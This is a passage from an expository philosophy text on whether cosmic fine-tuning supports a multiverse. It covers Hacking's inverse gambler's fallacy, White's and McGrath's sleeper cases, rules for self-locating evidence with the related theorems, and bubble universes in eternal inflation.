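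## Selection effects and the multiverse argument

The visitor in the casino would have seen the man's roll whatever came up, but nobody could observe a universe in which life was impossible. Philosophers disagree about whether this difference makes it reasonable to infer, from the fact that our universe permits life, that many universes exist.

### Fine-tuning and many universes

Fine-tuning is the claim that life is possible only if certain physical constants and initial conditions fall in a very narrow range. *The Fine-Tuning Argument* (Landsman, 2015) gives several examples. Neutrons are slightly heavier than protons. If they were lighter, protons would fall apart and there would be no chemistry as we know it. If they were too heavy, nuclear fusion could not power stars like the Sun. The density of the early universe also varied from place to place by about one part in 100,000. Variations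 less than a tenth of that size would have produced no galaxies, and variations more than ten times larger would have produced black holes instead of stars.

Suppose that chance sets the constants of each universe independently, and that each universe has a probability p of permitting life. The probability that at least one of n universes permits life is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is one in a million, there is a 63% chance that at least one of a million universes permits life. The existence of life therefore seems to favour a multiverse, a large collection of universes, over a single universe. This argument requires the constants to differ between universes, because a million universes with the same constants would be no more likely than one to permit life.

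The value of p is hard to determine. If a constant could take any positive value, no probability distribution would give equal chances to all ranges of equal width. Most of the philosophers discussed here set that problem aside and ask what would follow if p were small.

### Hacking's charge

In *The inverse gambler's fallacy*, Hacking (1987) objected to an idea associated with the physicist John Wheeler, in which universes follow one another in an endless series, each beginning with a big bang, collapsing and bouncing back with new, random constants. Hacking argued that someone who infers many earlier universes from the improbable constants of ours commits the inverse gambler's fallacy, like a gambler who walks in, sees a double six and concludes that the dice have already been rolled quite a few times that night.

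Hacking did not think the fallacy applied to a theory he attributed to the physicist Brandon Carter, in which all possible universes exist. Our universe is possible, so on this theory it must exist, and we could only find ourselves in a universe that supports our form of life. Hacking accepted this explanation because it is deductive and does not rely on chance.

Bostrom (2002), in *Fine-Tuning in Cosmology*, finds the exemption hard to defend. With enough of Wheeler's cycles, a universe like ours becomes as close to certain as you like. It would be odd for an explanation to work perfectly when such a universe is certain but fail completely when it is almost certain. Later critics of the multiverse argument have mostly dropped the exemption and applied Hacking's charge to every kind of multiverse.

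### Two ways to wake a sleeper

John Leslie and P. J. McGrath replied separately in 1988 that Hacking had left out an observation selection effect. Such an effect occurs when what we observe depends on the process that determines which cases we observe, or whether we are there to observe anything. Hacking's gambler could have seen any roll, but we could only have seen a universe that permits life.

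Goff (2024), in *Is the fine-tuning evidence for a multiverse?*, retells McGrath's example with a woman called Jane. She takes a nap while an unknown number of players each roll a pair of dice once. Someone will wake her only if at least one player rolls a double six. With one player, the chance of that is 1/36, or about 0.028. With ten players, it is

1 − (35/36)^10 ≈ 0.246

Jane's waking favours ten players over one by nearly 9 to 1. If she began with even odds, she should now be 90% sure that there were ten. Her inference is sound for the same reason as the one from the croupier's report in the casino.

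In *Fine-tuning and multiple universes*, White (2000) changed the case by giving each sleeper her own partner. The partner rolls once, and the sleeper wakes only if the roll is a double six. Jane's chance of waking is 1/36 whether hers is the only pair or one of a million. The likelihood ratio is 1, so waking gives her no evidence about the number of other pairs.

Jane can wake only to a double six in either version, so a selection effect alone does not justify the inference. In McGrath's version, anyone's double six would have woken her. White thinks we are more like the sleeper with a single partner, because if another universe had permitted life instead of ours, other beings would have lived in it and we would not have existed. White suggests that McGrath's version would fit only if we had been disembodied spirits looking for a universe to live in.

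### "This universe" and "some universe"

White distinguishes the statement that this universe permits life from the statement that some universe does. Suppose a big bang has k equally probable outcomes, only one of which permits life. The more universes there are, the more probable it is that some universe permits life. But if the outcomes are independent, the probability that this one does is 1/k however many others there are.

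We know that this universe permits life, which implies that some universe does. White argues that we must use our total evidence and cannot replace a specific fact with a vaguer one. He imagines feeling sick and hearing someone suggest that Adam got drunk last night. If White knew only that someone in the room felt sick, this might be evidence that Adam had been drinking. But White knows that he himself feels sick, and Adam's drinking would not make that more likely. Draper, Draper and Pust defend White's objection with their own analysis of total evidence in *Probabilistic Arguments for Multiple Universes* (2007).

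Bostrom replies with an argument from symmetry. If the existence of some life-permitting universe supports a multiverse, but the fact that ours permits life does not, then learning that the life-permitting universe is ours must cancel the support. Learning that it is a different universe would then have to increase the support. Bostrom sees no reason for this difference between our universe and the others.

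With dice, there can be a reason to treat one roll differently from another. Suppose that a croupier will certainly roll once today and may roll again. A double six on the first roll is no evidence of a second roll, but a double six on the second roll proves that there was one. White's position is equally consistent if our universe is like the first roll and would have existed whether or not there were others. If only one universe had existed and it might not have been ours, the comparison with the first roll fails and the symmetry argument is stronger.

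### Could we have lived elsewhere?

In *Multiple Universes and Observation Selection Effects* (2009), the philosopher Darren Bradley argues that the gambler's inference fails because of how the observed roll was selected, not because the evidence is specific. McGrath's sleeper also has specific evidence, because she can look at the dice that woke her and note that this very roll was a double six. She is still right to infer that there were probably many rolls.

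Bradley illustrates this with an urn. A coin toss decides whether the urn contains one ball or two, and further tosses decide whether each ball is small or big. If a hole lets out only small balls, the chance that a small ball comes out is 1/2 with one ball in the urn and 3/4 with two, so seeing a small ball favours two balls by 3 to 2. If a larger hole lets out one ball at random, the chance of a small ball is 1/2 either way. He thinks we are in the position of someone watching the small hole.

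Landsman argues that the second ball belongs in a second urn. An observer who can only draw from one particular urn has a 1/2 chance of getting a small ball however many urns there are. The hole still keeps big balls out, but this doesn't help the observer infer the number of urns.

Friederich compares these examples and concludes that the choice between them depends on whether it is rational to reason as if we could have lived in a different universe. Bradley thinks we could have. Our existence may require, for instance, a planet with water and creatures with a certain history, but another universe could have provided them.

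Bradley also argues that a multiverse gains support even if we could only have existed in this universe, because this universe is more likely to exist if there are many. He imagines a million people, each paired with a possible roll. If there will be only one roll, the experimenters bring only the person paired with that roll to the laboratory. If there will be a million rolls, they bring everyone. Someone brought to the laboratory therefore has evidence for a million rolls before she knows how any dice landed.

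This second argument no longer depends on fine-tuning, since the evidence is that our universe exists, not that it permits life. Goff also objects that infinitely many universes or people might have existed, so the chance of getting this particular one is 1/∞ with one universe or with any finite number. But if there are N equally likely possible universes, ten different universes are ten times as likely as one to include ours, however large N is. If these finite cases are no guide to the infinite one, the likelihood ratio is undefined, not 1.

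Goff also answers the objection that the sleepers exist before anyone rolls the dice, whereas we did not exist before our universe. He imagines that Jane discovers how she was conceived. A doctor who was having a breakdown rolled a pair of dice once and would fertilise the egg only on a double six. Jane concludes that many other doctors must have done the same. Goff thinks she is mistaken because the other doctors' rolls had no effect on the one that led to her.

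If the doctor could have kept rolling dice for the same egg, Jane could reasonably infer that there were many rolls. Goff points out that this would correspond to one universe having many chances to get the right constants, not to many universes. But in Goff's original story, Jane's discovery may still be some evidence that many other doctors roll dice, because more people would then have a history like hers, and she has learned that she is one of them.

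### Rules for evidence about oneself

Philosophers call such evidence self-locating, because it concerns a person's own place in the world. In *Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence*, Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell (2021) argue that rival stories about dice will not settle the dispute without general rules for handling this evidence.

One objection to White's argument concerns his step from the chance that a universe permits life to the probability that ours does. Suppose that either Universe One exists alone or Universe Two exists as well, and that each universe has a label on the outside that its inhabitants cannot see. The chance of life in Universe One is the same in both cases. But the inhabitants do not know which universe they are in, so that chance does not determine how probable it was that "my universe" would contain life.

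Isaacs and colleagues compare three rules in a simple model with either one universe or four. Each universe is a room with a 1/4 chance of being black, and you find yourself in a black room. The table shows how much this raises the odds of four universes against one, first when every room contains one person, then when each room has a 1/10 chance of containing anyone.

| Rule | What it compares | Every room has a person | 1/10 chance of a person |
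|---|---|---|---|
| Compartmentalized conditionalization | The chance that someone has your evidence | 2.73 times | 3.85 times |
| Self-indication | The expected number of people with your evidence | 4 times | 4 times |
| Self-sampling | The expected share of all people who have your evidence, counted as zero if there are no people | No change | 3.44 times |

The self-sampling figure shows how the rarity of life can make a difference. The chance that anyone exists is 0.1 with one room and 1 − 0.9^4, or 0.344, with four. If anyone exists, the expected share of people in black rooms is 1/4 in both cases, so the shares cancel and the ratio is 0.344/0.1, or 3.44.

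All three rules favour four universes when life is rare, but self-indication favours them just as strongly when life is certain. In a 2003 postscript, White argued that fine-tuning should even weaken a case based on self-indication, because extra universes would add fewer observers. Isaacs and colleagues answer that fine-tuning reduces the expected number of observers by the same proportion whether there is one universe or many. They agree with White's main point that an argument based on self-indication does not depend on fine-tuning.

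Each rule also has unwelcome results. Suppose a coin toss decides what three people see. If it lands heads, one sees a red light and two see green. If it lands tails, two see red and one sees green. If you see red, tails should be twice as likely as heads. Compartmentalized conditionalization leaves the odds unchanged because someone sees red either way.

Self-indication favours hypotheses with enormous populations, whatever the details of your evidence. Self-sampling can make you almost certain that humanity will soon die out, even if you know the physical chance is one in a million. This is because people alive now would be a tiny share of everyone who ever lived if humanity lasted another billion years.

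### The two theorems

Since none of the three rules is satisfactory, Isaacs and colleagues proved two theorems about any rule that meets these conditions:

- **Separable priors.** Before you take account of your evidence, the features of each universe are independent of the others and follow the same probability distribution, however many universes there are. The chance p that a universe has observers is more than 0 and less than 1.
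- **Local evidence.** Universes that are exact duplicates internally give their inhabitants equivalent evidence.
- **Evidential posteriors.** If the inhabited universes in two possible worlds match one for one in their inhabitants' evidence, updating does not favour either world over the other.
- **Observers.** After updating, you give no probability to there being no observers.

According to the first theorem, under these conditions our evidence favours n universes over one for any possible n greater than 1 and less than 1/p. The second theorem removes the upper limit but adds a condition called ordinariness, which requires that our evidence would not favour one universe over many if every universe had observers. Isaacs and colleagues are less confident about this condition. Self-sampling can violate it if our universe has fewer inhabitants than we would expect an inhabited universe to have.

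The case of two universes shows how the first proof works. Suppose p is 1/36. The chance that exactly one universe has observers is 1/36 if there is one universe, and 2 × 1/36 × 35/36, or about 1/18.5, if there are two. An empty universe makes no difference to anyone's evidence, so given that exactly one universe is inhabited, updating on that evidence cannot favour either hypothesis. Since observers exist, if there is only one universe, it must be inhabited, but if there are two, both might be. The odds of two universes against one must therefore rise by a factor of at least 1.94.

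White's sleeper case is consistent with the theorem, because his sleepers exist whether or not they wake, so every pair includes an observer and p is 1. For universes that might have had no observers, White's answer requires giving up one of the conditions. If he accepts the others, he must say that our evidence counts against a world with one inhabited universe and one empty one, relative to a world with only the inhabited one, even though the observers in both worlds have the same evidence. He could defend this by saying that our universe might have been the empty one, but he would then have to reject the condition on evidential posteriors.

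Isaacs and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions are idealised. Universes in actual physical theories may not be independent, and someone who believes that God would ensure life in at least one universe does not have separable priors. The theorems also concern only whether the evidence supports a multiverse. Whether a multiverse is probable also depends on its prior probability.

### Planets and bubble universes

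Friederich, writing before the theorems, suggested that accepted standards of rationality may not settle whether the multiverse argument is fallacious. He compared it with inferring that other planets exist from Earth's suitability for life. Earth's size, chemistry and distance from the Sun all had to be suitable, but this hardly seems mysterious because we know there are many planets and we could only live on a suitable one. If we had no independent evidence of other planets, he argued, someone could coherently call Earth's suitability a lucky coincidence and reject the inference to other planets as the inverse gambler's fallacy.

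The theorems make that position harder to hold, since it too would have to break one of their conditions, but they do not refute someone who is willing to break one. Friederich thinks that independent evidence of other universes would make the dispute unnecessary, as it has for planets, but he expects it to be very hard to obtain.

Goff defends Hacking's charge against a multiverse that physicists take seriously. In the theory of eternal inflation, space as a whole never stops expanding rapidly, but the rapid expansion does stop in some regions, and each of these becomes a "bubble" universe like ours. String theory allows about 10^500 forms of local physics, and random processes may determine which form each bubble has.

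Some philosophers answer White by suggesting that a universe with different constants would not have been ours. If so, more universes would make it more likely that ours exists. Goff thinks this is implausible for bubble universes. He identifies our bubble with the region of space it came from, much as we identify an adult with the embryo they once were. That region could have turned out lifeless, and the number of other bubbles made no difference to how it turned out.

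If Goff is right, supporters of this multiverse lose one of their answers to White. But his argument about bubbles does not undermine the theorems, because they do not assume that our universe had to have the constants it has. Whether they apply to inflation depends on whether bubbles that form in the same background space are independent enough to satisfy the condition on priors.

### What the experiments can add

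Participants in the experiments on the retrospective gambler's fallacy estimated only how many earlier trials there had been, whereas Hacking and White dispute whether other universes exist. The visitor imagined in the experiments could have seen an ordinary roll instead, so the experiments did not test how people reason when they could have observed only the rare outcome.

The same bias may help explain why the multiverse argument appeals to people. Someone who infers a long evening of rolling from three sixes may also feel that a fine-tuned universe suggests many others, without asking how they came to observe it. That would be a poor reason to accept the argument, but the argument could still be valid. People who have learned to recognise the inverse gambler's fallacy can make the opposite mistake and see it in McGrath's example, where Jane is right to infer that there were probably many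 players.
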